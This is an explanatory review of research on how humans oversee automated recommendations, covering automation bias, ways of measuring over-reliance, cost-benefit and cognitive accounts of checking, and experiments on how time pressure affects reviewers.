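# How time pressure, colleagues and case complexity affect human oversight of automated recommendations

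## What overseeing a recommendation means and how acceptance is measured

In human oversight of automated recommendations, a system proposes a decision and a person decides whether to accept it. Hospitals, airlines, insurers, welfare offices and armed forces use this arrangement for some decisions. It protects people from the system's mistakes only if the person checks the recommendations before approving them, and psychologists have doubted since the early days of cockpit automation that this happens reliably.

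A radiologist in an emergency department is looking at a scan of a patient's head. Software has highlighted one region and estimated the probability that the patient is bleeding into the brain. The radiologist is the reviewer, the person who can accept, change or reject what the system recommends. If the software is wrong and the radiologist accepts its reading, a bleed goes untreated or a healthy patient is treated unnecessarily. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use a scan of this kind as a worked example in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system's operation and output and intervene when risks require it, and they judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

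Adding a reviewer does not guarantee less harm. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) lists further requirements: overseers must know enough about the system, be able to change the outcome, stay attentive and have some motive to do the task well. Working conditions affect several of these requirements at once, and three conditions come up repeatedly.

A reviewer is under time pressure when a deadline, quota or caseload leaves them less time for a case than they would otherwise take. The presence of a colleague means the reviewer can get someone else's judgement on the same case. Case complexity covers how many pieces of information a case contains, how they interact and how uncertain they are. People usually expect oversight to get worse when time is short, when the reviewer works alone and when the case is hard. Each of these is an empirical claim that could turn out false.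 For example, a hurried reviewer might ignore the system and go with a first impression, and a reviewer with a colleague might leave the checking to the colleague.

### Commission and omission errors

Automation bias is using a system's output instead of seeking and weighing other information. It leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the reviewer follows a wrong recommendation although other available information contradicts it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots did so, although cockpit indicators contradicted the checklist. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake. In an omission error, the reviewer misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example,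 an aircraft drifts off its altitude, the autopilot gives no alert, and the pilot does not compare the altimeter with the flight plan.

Both definitions apply only when the reviewer could have found evidence against the recommendation. If the software misses a bleed that no radiologist could have seen on the scan, a radiologist who approves the reading has made a mistake, but verification (checking a recommendation against other evidence) would not have prevented it.

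Jovchevski and colleagues also separate weak automation bias, where the person never consults the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, where the person sees the evidence and defers to the system anyway. They suggest that errors under an unreasonable workload may not count as automation bias. That makes sense in an ethical inquiry, where part of the aim is to decide who is at fault. But when the aim is to find out whether oversight works, a wrong approval counts whatever its cause, since the patient with the missed bleed is no better off if the radiologist had no time to look.

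### Why the acceptance rate is not enough

The easiest figure for an organisation to collect is the acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that its reviewers approve. On its own, this rate doesn't show how carefully reviewers check the recommendations, because a high rate may simply mean that the system is usually right. If a system is right 98 times in 100, a perfect reviewer accepts 98 recommendations, but a reviewer who barely reads them might accept just as many.

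Two other measures are more informative. Over-reliance is usually expressed as the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer accepts, and under-reliance as the share of right recommendations that the reviewer rejects. Calculating either requires someone to establish which recommendations were right.

Suppose a system decides 100 yes-or-no cases and gets 90 of them right. Reviewer A reads the files, while Reviewer B rejects one recommendation in ten at random without reading them. The figures for B are expected averages.

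| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 90) | 88 | 81 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 10) | 2 | 9 |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 90% |
| Over-reliance | 20% | 90% |
| Under-reliance | 2% | 10% |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 96 | 82 |

Both reviewers accept 90 recommendations and overrule ten, but B accepts nine of the ten wrong recommendations and overrules nine correct ones. The office would make more correct decisions, 90 in total, by applying every recommendation unread. Counting corrections instead of acceptances would not distinguish the reviewers either, since the two counts always add up to 100. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate is not the same as desirable oversight, and recommends that organisations combine such metrics with reviews of individual cases.

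A is better than B at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses this ability using signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer separates signals from noise. The hit rate is how often people follow correct advice (98% for A, 90% for B), and the false-alarm rate is how often they follow incorrect advice (20% for A, 90% for B). B's two rates are equal, as expected when a reviewer cannot tell correct advice from incorrect advice at all.

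Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make a related distinction between two sources of loss when people work with a system. One is following the system too often or too seldom, and the other, which they call discrimination loss, is following it on the wrong occasions. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. Urging B to be more sceptical, for example, would make things worse, because if B rejected half of all recommendations at random, only 50 of the 100 decisions would be correct.

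Over-reliance is hard to measure precisely because good systems seldom err. Reviewer A's 20% is based on ten cases, so one more mistake by the reviewer would make it 30%. Experimenters can add errors to get steadier numbers, but participants may notice and treat the system differently from one they would use at work.

### Measures that need a first judgement

A radiologist who sees no bleed and then learns that the software found none either has not relied on the software. If both are wrong, an over-reliance rate would still count the case. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when a person's initial decision and the advice agree, and Guo and colleagues define their reliance level only over cases where the two differ.

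To find those cases, researchers ask people for a judgement, show them the advice, then ask again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used this sequence. It also found no agreement on what to count as over-reliance. Ten of the studies counted every accepted wrong recommendation, while ten others took the person's first judgement into account, so the term can have different meanings in different papers.

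In a negative consultation, a person's first judgement is correct, but they switch to a wrong answer after receiving wrong advice. Of the before-and-after measures, this is the closest to the concern about oversight. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012), a doctoral thesis on software that advises doctors about prescriptions, lists negative consultations among the signs that a system is influencing decisions. In a positive consultation, the person corrects a wrong first judgement after receiving correct advice. Unless researchers record the first judgement, they cannot tell a negative consultation from a mistake the reviewer would have made alone.

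In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) counted 38 negative and 29 positive consultations among 560 aided estimates by pathology experts, and report a negative consultation rate of about 7%. This rate is not comparable with the 20% or 90% in the table above, because its denominator includes all the estimates on which the advice was right and no negative consultation could occur.

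A simpler approach is to compare accuracy before and after the advice, separately for right and wrong advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct feedback from an AI model and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback. These are net changes, so switches in opposite directions cancel out.

All these two-step experiments may make reviewers look more careful than they would be at work, because participants who commit to an answer before seeing the recommendation have at least looked at the file. Guo and colleagues count this as an advantage, since it excludes participants who anchor on the recommendation and never form a view of their own. But reviewers who receive the file and the recommendation together may do exactly that.

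When the decision is a number, researchers usually measure how far the person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Say an insurance assessor puts the damage to a car at €4,000, the system recommends €6,000, and the assessor settles on €4,500. The weight of advice is (4,500 − 4,000) ÷ (6,000 − 4,000), or 0.25, because the assessor has moved a quarter of the way to the recommendation. Staying at €4,000 gives 0 and adopting €6,000 gives 1. Going down to €3,500, away from the advice, gives −0.25, and overshooting to €7,000 gives 1.5. If the assessor's first estimate was already €6,000, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined. When the first estimate is close to the recommendation, small shifts give large values, so moving €100 from €5,900 to €6,000 counts as full adoption.

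Rosbach and colleagues note that researchers often clip values outside the range from 0 to 1, which can hide the true size of the effect. For comparison, they cite earlier work in which people moved on average about 30% of the way towards outside advice, and a study of family doctors assessing cancer risk with an AI model, where the mean weight was about 0.54. A higher weight is not necessarily worse, because the formula does not take the correct answer into account. With a weight of 0.25, the assessor moved too little towards the recommendation if the damage really comes to €6,000, but if it comes to €4,000, the system induced an error of €500.

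### The flight-task experiment

Researchers can also find out what the system changes by including a control group that works without it. An experiment on automation bias from the 1990s included such a group. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the experiment in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), and Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a final report to NASA.

Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges for events that required a button press, 100 in all. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The aid was right on 88 events, stayed silent on six, and gave an instruction that conflicted with the gauges or the map on another six. The experimenters had told these students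 that the aid could fail and that the other instruments never did.

Aided participants missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events. Unaided participants, who received no prompts at all, missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. Aided participants made even more commission errors, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one of them followed none.

Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. According to the abstract of the 1999 article, unaided participants outperformed aided ones, which is true of the monitoring task but not of the total score.

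In Skitka's data, aided participants got 83.03 of the 88 events that the aid handled properly right, compared with 71.85 for unaided participants, a gain of about 11 events. On the other 12 events, aided participants got 5.64 right and unaided participants 11.83, a loss of about 6. Each failure of the aid therefore reduced the number of correct responses by roughly four times as much as each correct prompt increased it, but aided participants still did better overall because correct prompts were so much more common. If people had behaved the same way with a worse aid, the advantage would have disappeared at around 20 failures in 100 events. That is a large assumption, since people may well grow warier of an aid that fails more often.

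Aided participants guessed on average that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar margin. Overestimating the aid's reliability therefore does not seem to explain their errors. Errors were more common among those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map, but this is a correlation among about forty students who took part for course credit and had nothing at stake. The experiment did not vary time pressure, task difficulty or whether participants worked alone, although Skitka's group later compared one-person with two-person crews.

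Professionals make commission errors too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the system would seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

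## When checking a recommendation is worth the effort

The radiologists who accepted wrong mammogram suggestions could have relied on their own reading of the images, and the students in the flight task could have looked at their gauges. People may skip such checks because checking takes effort and usually turns up nothing. Building on this idea, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance is a strategic choice rather than an unavoidable weakness of human thinking. In their account, a person who receives a recommendation can accept it, verify it or solve the task alone. People weigh the time and mental effort each option takes against benefits such as pay or professional accomplishment, often without noticing. For instance, people rarely use a suggested auto-reply for an important email to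 their boss, because a bad reply would matter.

A simple rule captures the core of the account:

check if p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, d is the chance that checking a wrong recommendation reveals the error, L is the loss that catching the error avoids, and c is the effort of checking. The left-hand side is the average loss that a check avoids. The rule is a simplification, and Vasconcelos and colleagues do not write their framework as a formula.

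### A worked example

Suppose an insurer's system recommends paying a repair bill. Five per cent of its recommendations are wrong, and each wrong payment costs €200. An assessor who checks the photos and the invoice catches 80% of the errors, and each check takes €3 worth of the assessor's time. Checking saves 0.05 × 0.8 × €200 = €8 on average, which is more than €3, so the assessor should check. The table shows how much each factor must change, with the others unchanged, before it is better to accept the recommendation without checking.

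| Factor | Starting value | Accepting unread is better |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the recommendation is wrong (p) | 5% | below about 1.9% |
| Chance that checking reveals the error (d) | 80% | below 30% |
| Loss avoided (L) | €200 | below €75 |
| Cost of checking (c) | €3 | above €8 |

If the insurer improves the system so that only 1% of its recommendations are wrong, a check saves €1.60 on average, which is less than the €3 it costs. So better systems should get less scrutiny, and most of the few errors they still make will go through.

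Time pressure raises the cost of checking, because every minute spent on one file leaves less time for the next, and lowers the chance of finding an error, because a hurried look misses more. If the cost rises to €5, checking is still worthwhile because it saves €8. If the cost stays at €3 but the detection rate falls to 40%, checking saves €4, which is still more than it costs. If both change, the assessor would spend €5 to save €4, and should accept the recommendation without checking.

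The effect of complexity is less predictable. A complicated claim might double the cost of checking to €6 and cut the detection rate to 50%, in which case a check saves €5, less than it costs. But the system may also make more errors on complicated claims. If it is wrong on 10% of them, a check saves €10 and is worthwhile again. Whether people check complex cases more or less often than simple ones should therefore depend partly on whether they know that the system makes more errors on them.

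Consulting a colleague can raise the detection rate, but it takes up two people's time. On the original claim, suppose the pair would catch 95% of errors at a cost of €6. That saves €1.50 more than the assessor checking alone, but costs €3 more. On a harder claim, suppose the assessor alone would catch only 30% of errors and the pair would catch 70%. Checking alone then saves €3 and costs €3, while checking together saves €7 and costs €6. On these numbers, a colleague is worth consulting only on the harder claim.

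Having a colleague can also make each person feel less responsible for the outcome, which is one cause of what psychologists call social loafing. If the assessor feels responsible for only a third of the €200 the insurer could lose, a check seems to save about €2.67, so the assessor accepts the recommendation without checking it.

The rule leaves out the risk that a check will lead the reviewer to overturn a correct recommendation. If each wrongly refused bill also costs €200, checking stops being worthwhile once the reviewer overturns more than about 2.6% of correct recommendations. The careful Reviewer A in the earlier example rejected 2.2%, only slightly below that limit. When a system is right 95% of the time, the reviewer sees 19 correct recommendations that could be wrongly overturned for every incorrect one.

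It also leaves out the option of ignoring the system. *Recommendations with Costly Verification* (2026), a theoretical model of shoppers on a platform, includes that option. Shoppers who can check a recommendation easily do so, and those who find it hard accept without checking, but only if that is better on average than turning the product down. By the same logic, a reviewer with no time to check a system they distrust might ignore it.

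### Testing the account with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their framework in five online studies with 731 participants. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right exactly 80% of the time. People working alone in pilot studies did about as well (83.5%), so participants had no general reason to defer to the AI or to ignore it. They received feedback on the practice mazes but not on the test mazes.

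When participants saw only the AI's answer, they accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than on small ones (10 by 10). This fits the rule, since tracing a path through a larger maze takes more effort. Another study kept the mazes at 50 by 50 squares and varied the reward. Its 114 participants earned one cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, and they accepted fewer wrong answers in the 50-cent half.

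The bonus study is the better evidence that over-reliance is a strategic choice, because paying people more for being right reduced it while the mazes and the AI's accuracy stayed the same. A fixed habit would not have changed with pay. The researchers also tried to put a monetary value on effort by offering participants less money for mazes on which the AI's path was highlighted. Participants gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for this help on medium mazes than on small ones.

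The mazes are a favourable setting for the account, though. Anyone who traces the path carefully will almost certainly find out whether the AI is wrong, whereas a doctor or a welfare officer can read a whole file and still not know whether the recommendation is wrong. The participants were also crowdworkers with little to lose, and some enjoyed the puzzles, so checking took them less effort than it would take someone on their two-hundredth file of the week.

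### When acceptance is sensible and when it is a bias

Accepting a recommendation without reading it is a sensible way to save effort if the person has the four quantities roughly right and counts the whole loss. The clearest sign of bias is that the person accepts recommendations just as often when the stakes rise or the system starts to fail more often. A single wrong approval doesn't prove bias, since even an ideal reviewer who follows the rule will let some errors through.

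The flight-task students' behavior only partly fits the rule. They had little reason to spend effort on the gauges because nothing was at stake, but their low estimate of the aid's reliability should have made them check more than necessary. The cost-benefit account can still explain their behavior if we assume that checking felt very effortful, but this is a weakness, because unmeasured effort can explain almost any failure to check. Only studies that measure the effort or deliberately vary one of the factors can test the account.

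Even a perfectly rational reviewer may check less than the people affected would want. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) analyse a decision maker who receives advice, decides how much more information to gather, and then acts. The decision maker bears the burden of gathering information, but the researchers judge the advice only by the quality of the final action. They prove that with just two possible states of the world, such as bleed or no bleed, advice never lowers the average quality of decisions, because what it adds always makes up for any information the decision maker no longer gathers.

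With three possible states, advice can lead to a worse decision. In the paper's example, a patient may be at low risk and benefit a little from treatment, be severely ill and benefit a lot, or have a condition that makes treatment harmful. Without advice, the doctor orders tests. Advice can make the doctor confident enough to skip them, even though the tests would have helped the patient more than the advice did. This happens even though the doctor in the model is unbiased and interprets the advice perfectly, because testing takes the doctor's time and effort while the patient is the one harmed by a worse decision. Real reviewers, who misjudge how accurate a system is, may do worse than the model even in yes-or-no cases.

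Pressure does not always reduce effort in these models. *Human and Machine*, by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, describes a person with limited mental capacity who gets accurate but sometimes incomplete information from a machine. The machine improves overall accuracy, though it can increase some types of error, such as false positives. It can also lead the person to think harder when they are most constrained, for instance by a deadline or other tasks. This makes sense if someone in a hurry would otherwise have guessed. Once the machine's information has answered part of the question, working out the rest may be worth the effort.

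Reviewers also need to learn how often a system is wrong, and they learn little if they never check. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, built this into a computer simulation. Four hundred simulated agents repeatedly chose whether to solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. Verifying showed them how good the answer was, while accepting it unchecked gave them a less precise and more favourable impression. Biswas then made accepting without checking more attractive to agents whose neighbours had done so more. As this influence rose from zero to its strongest setting, the share of tasks agents verified fell from 29% to 0.2%.

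Biswas also tested remedies for a poor system on hard tasks, where agents had verified only 4% of tasks when unchecked use was visible. Cutting the effort of checking by three quarters raised this to 12%. Letting agents see their neighbours verify raised it to 100%, at the strength Biswas chose for this effect.

These figures come from a simulation and are not evidence about people. The agents copy one another because Biswas wrote copying into their decision rule, and Biswas presents the model as a tool for isolating mechanisms, not as a forecast. The ranking of remedies also depends on the model's settings. Seeing a neighbour verify a recommendation had more than three times the weight of seeing one accept it unchecked, and in a sensitivity analysis in the same paper, the effort of checking was the most influential factor for poor systems and hard tasks. The simulation suggests the hypothesis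 that making checking easier may do little in an office where people can see that none of their colleagues check.

### Attention

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) attributes failures to check automation to limited attention rather than to a judgment about whether checking is worth the effort. When people have several things to do, they shift their attention away from whatever the automation seems to be handling. Usually nothing bad happens, which reinforces the habit. Over time, a reviewer may stop looking at the underlying evidence without ever deciding to. A reviewer may also look at the evidence and fail to take it in, as when a driver looks straight at a cyclist and pulls out anyway. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that these lapses affect experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not eliminate them.

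On this account, a reviewer who has seen a long run of correct recommendations may overestimate how well they check. They open the file as they always have and assume that they would notice a problem. In the terms of the rule, their estimate of the chance of detecting an error stays the same even though the real chance has dropped.

### Anchoring

The recommendation may also distort the judgement of people who do look at the evidence. In the 1970s, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described anchoring, in which people start from a number they have just seen and adjust too little. An assessor who first sees the system's figure of €6,000 and then finds damage worth €4,000 might settle on €5,000.

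Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, express this as a formula for yes-or-no decisions:

final odds = (odds from the evidence)^α × (odds from the system)^β × (prior odds)^γ

A person who weighs everything correctly has all three exponents equal to 1. Suppose a scan favours "no bleed" by 3 to 1, the software's output favours "bleed" by 2 to 1, and the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand. The odds of a bleed are then 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, so a radiologist with correct weights decides that there is no bleed. If the radiologist is anchored on the software and β is 2, the odds become 1/3 × 4 = 4/3, and the radiologist decides that there is a bleed despite having read the scan just as well. This resembles what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias.

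Anchoring and the cost-benefit account may overlap. Rastogi and colleagues draw on Lieder and others, who argue that it can be rational to stop adjusting early and trade accuracy for time, because each further adjustment takes effort and improves the estimate by less. If so, people should stay closer to the anchor when time is short. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) also proposes this, and Rastogi and colleagues found that extra time reduced anchoring.

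### Evidence accumulation

Drift-diffusion models describe quick decisions between two answers. A person gathers noisy evidence until the total reaches the boundary for one of the answers. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023) sets out the basic version, in which the drift rate is the speed at which the person gathers evidence and the distance between the boundaries reflects how cautious they are. A further parameter covers the time for perceiving the case and pressing the button. Many versions add a starting point, which need not be halfway between the boundaries. Advice can move it towards the recommended answer, so that the person needs less evidence to accept the recommendation than to reject it.

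An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. The boundary for "reject" is at 0, the boundary for "accept" is at a, and the person starts at z. The recommendation is wrong, and the evidence drifts towards "reject" at a rate of 0.5, with a standard amount of noise. The chance of accepting anyway is (e^z − 1) ÷ (e^a − 1). With the boundaries 2 units apart and a start in the middle, that is 27%. If the advice moves the starting point to 70% of the distance from "reject" to "accept", the chance rises to 48%. If the person is also in a hurry and halves the distance between the boundaries, with the same relative starting point, it rises to 59%. In this example, a shifted starting point increases wrong acceptances more when people decide on little evidence.

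van Rossum (2025), in *Under Pressure*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, offers a small illustration. Seventy-four participants judged patterns resembling QR codes, with advice that they received from either an AI or a human adviser. The advice was right 60% or 80% of the time, and participants had either enough time or too little. Advice mainly shifted the starting point, and it generally did so more when it was accurate and when time was short.

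The results differed between AI and human advisers, however. With enough time, participants who received poor AI advice started out leaning against it. Time pressure weakened this aversion but did not make people rely more on good AI advice. With human advisers, time pressure increased agreement only when the advice was good. These differences need replication, because there were many combinations and only about half of the participants saw each kind of adviser. It also makes sense to start out leaning towards the advice if an adviser is right 80% of the time, so a shift in starting point is not a bias in itself.

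van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, found something different when they asked people to judge X-rays for fractures. Participants took longer over advice that supposedly came from an algorithm than over advice that supposedly came from a person. The model attributed this to wider boundaries, meaning more caution, and found no difference in starting preference between the advisers. Since the comparison was between two kinds of adviser, advice may still have shifted the starting point by a similar amount for both.

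People can also require less evidence because of how a system presents its output. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared a design that recommends an answer with one that helps people test hypotheses. Their 290 participants performed equally well with both, but recommendations led them to accept less evidence as sufficient and changed which errors they made. Experts were as susceptible as novices, which is hard to explain with a pure cost-benefit account because experts should find checking easier and more productive.

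### How to tell the accounts apart

The accounts imply different effects of changing the task. If reviewers weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, they should check more when the stakes are higher. If the problem is attention, higher stakes should help only while reviewers have attention to spare, and the benefit should fade during a long run of correct recommendations. If reviewers anchor on the recommendation, hiding it until they have made their own estimate should help even when checking is no easier. Hiding it would also remove a starting-point shift from that first estimate, though the shift could return once the recommendation appears.

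Records of what reviewers look at would also help distinguish why they accept wrong recommendations. A reviewer who has decided that checking isn't worth the effort will not open the file. An inattentive reviewer may open it but not remember what it contained, while an anchored reviewer can describe the contrary evidence but gives it too little weight. Response times can reveal a starting point shifted toward acceptance, because this shift makes wrong acceptances unusually fast.

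Few studies collect such data. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on false statements by AI advisers, found that nearly every study measured reliance, but many did not measure scepticism or verification. When a study finds only that hurried participants accepted more wrong answers, any of these accounts could explain that result.

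## Less time for each decision

Researchers have tested the effect of time pressure by giving people the same cases and the same system and shortening only the time allowed. The tests have used drone images, luggage X-rays, tissue samples and logic puzzles, among other tasks. Hurried people usually make more mistakes. It is less clear whether they also follow the system more, and following it more is not always bad.

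In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked participants to detect targets in a simulated drone task with the help of a diagnostic system, varying the time allowed and the system's reliability. Participants with less time depended on the system more, which improved overall performance when the system was highly reliable and worsened it when reliability was low. The researchers suggested that time pressure might be a way to stop people from underusing highly reliable systems.

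The relative accuracy of the person and the system explains this pattern. Suppose a hurried person working alone gets 75% of cases right. Leaving a case to a system that is right 95% of the time raises the chance of a correct decision by 20 percentage points on average, and leaving it to one that is right 60% of the time lowers it by 15. Either way, the person catches fewer of the system's errors, so over-reliance can rise even when decisions improve.

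### Searching less of the image

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, found that people did not depend more on the system when they had less time. The 45 participants, all novices, looked for guns and knives in X-rays of bags, with 5 or 10 seconds for each bag. They saw only a small window of the image at a time and moved it with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each bag they inspected. In half of the 240 trials, a red or green signal first showed whether the system had detected a threat. The system classified 85% of the bags correctly.

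Participants with 10 seconds judged 90.4% of bags correctly, compared with 83.7% for those with 5 seconds. The drop in accuracy was about the same with and without the system. When a bag contained no weapon, participants with less time uncovered less of the image before clearing it. The system's advice also led participants to stop searching these bags earlier, but the two effects did not reinforce each other.

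Rieger and colleagues give two reasons why their result differs from Rice's. Earlier experiments imposed much stronger time pressure, which may have forced people to depend on the system. The bags were also fairly easy to judge. Participants got 88.3% right on their own and 86.3% with the system's help, so they had nothing to gain by deferring to a system that was right 85% of the time.

Time pressure reduced accuracy more on bags that contained a weapon (by 9.4 points) than on harmless bags (by 4.0). Participants knew that a bag they failed to judge in time would count as harmless, so some of the extra misses may have occurred because they ran out of time. The system missed only two weapons per participant, compared with 16 false alarms, so the experiment provides little evidence about omission errors under time pressure.

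The researchers placed 70% of the weapons in the same quarter of the image. Participants with 10 seconds found weapons equally well in the usual and unusual places, but those with 5 seconds were 4.8 points less accurate when the weapon was somewhere unusual. If reviewers behave in the same way, the extra errors they miss under a shorter deadline will mostly be ones they don't expect.

Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* reports two further experiments, in which participants searched for target letters in a simulated medical image. Time pressure made people worse at detecting targets when they worked alone, but not when they had a highly reliable system. Participants again searched less when they were hurried and when they had the system, which the researchers take as a sign that they followed it without checking thoroughly. Yet people with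 the system always did worse than the system alone. They deferred to it enough to offset the effect of the deadline, but overruled it often enough to lose some of its accuracy.

### Advice before or after the person's own judgement

The same two researchers also ran two luggage experiments in which participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. In the first, the system's advice came before the inspection, and time pressure lowered performance both with and without the system. In the second, participants inspected the image, then saw the advice and then decided, and time pressure lowered performance only for people who worked without the system.

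A likely reason is that early advice changes how people search. Someone who knows the system found nothing has less reason to keep looking, especially when time is short. If the system has missed a knife, that person will probably miss it too. When the person inspects first, they and the system make separate judgements, so each can catch what the other misses.

Suppose a hurried screener misses 20% of knives and the system misses 5%. If their misses are unrelated and the screener opens every bag that either one flags, only 1% of knives get through, though there will be more false alarms. If the screener instead clears every bag that the system clears, at least 5% get through. In both luggage experiments, participants who had a system's help mostly performed worse than the system alone. The order of advice differed between two separate experiments, so some other difference between them could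 account for the result.

Swaroop and colleagues avoided this problem in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* by assigning the order at random. Participants prescribed medicine to imaginary sick aliens, using rules and symptoms on the screen. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. With half credit for the inferior medicine, its accuracy was 70%. The researchers counted any answer that matched a wrong or inferior recommendation as over-reliance, so their measure includes some mild errors.

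In their first experiment, 159 participants worked on puzzles in four five-minute blocks, alternating between blocks with a 60-second timer for each puzzle and blocks without one. Among those who saw the advice first, over-reliance was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who had worked with the timer kept up the faster pace in later blocks without it, so the comparison probably understates the timer's effect.

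The second experiment avoided this carry-over by having each of its 316 participants work for 20 minutes either with the timer throughout or without it. The table gives their average results.

| Advice | Timer | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 66% | 86 | – |
| None | Yes | 51% | 44 | – |
| Before own answer | No | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Before own answer | Yes | 74% | 41 | 59% |
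| After own answer | No | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| After own answer | Yes | 76% | 55 | 44% |
| Random mix of all three | No | 73% | 76 | 50% |
| Random mix of all three | Yes | 73% | 54 | 44% |

When the advice came first, the timer raised over-reliance by 18 percentage points. When participants had to answer first, over-reliance rose by eight points, which Swaroop and colleagues describe as a marginal increase. In the group that received a random mix, average over-reliance was slightly lower with the timer.

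Accuracy fell by only three points in the group that saw the advice first, because following the AI was often right. The hurried participants in this group also worked almost twice as fast, taking 41 seconds per puzzle instead of 76, which allows about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes instead of 16. By a rough calculation, they earned about 22 points for correct answers in that time and the others about 12, so an employer who counted correct decisions per hour would consider the timer a great success. But the hurried participants also followed about seven poor recommendations, compared with three for the others.

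Time pressure can also apply at different stages of a decision. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, studied people who formed a first answer before they received an AI's suggestion. Participants were more likely to follow the suggestion when they had longer to make the final decision. The effect of the time they had to form the first answer depended on the task.

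This suggests that time pressure does not always favour the system. Changing an answer takes time, so a hurried person may keep the one they already have. That answer is probably the system's if they saw the advice first. People who answered before seeing the advice may stick with their own answer, and so reject correct advice as well as wrong advice.

### More errors or larger ones

Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology professionals, 15 of whom had more than 15 years of experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an estimate from an AI model. A 10-second countdown ran for half of the images in each round. The model was real rather than simulated, and it was highly accurate on about half of the images but made substantial errors on the rest.

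The AI helped on the whole. Without a countdown, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone and 11.7 with the AI. With the countdown, the figures were 15.3 and 12.2. The evidence that the countdown hurt accuracy was borderline when the experts worked alone and weaker when they had the AI.

The researchers treated an estimate of the share of tumour cells as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum needed for direct DNA sequencing. Negative consultations, in which experts gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one, were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) in each condition. But when experts made this mistake under time pressure, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without the countdown.

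The errors could get larger without becoming more common. For example, suppose 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, an expert first says 22%, and the AI says 40%. The expert might then move to 30% with plenty of time, or to 36% in a hurry. Both answers are on the wrong side of the threshold, so each counts as one negative consultation, but the first is off by 10 percentage points and the second by 16.

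The evidence for both findings is thin. With so few negative consultations, the experiment could have missed a real change in how often they occur. If we treat the judgements as independent, the data are compatible with time pressure raising the rate by about four percentage points or lowering it by as much. The difference in error size is based on 19 judgements in each condition, and individual errors varied so much that a gap of eight points could well be chance. The researchers report only descriptive statistics for this comparison.

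They have firmer evidence that reliance increased. They measured it with a variant of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1:

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

Its average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. In a separate model of how the experts combined the two estimates, the weight on the AI's estimate also rose, from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

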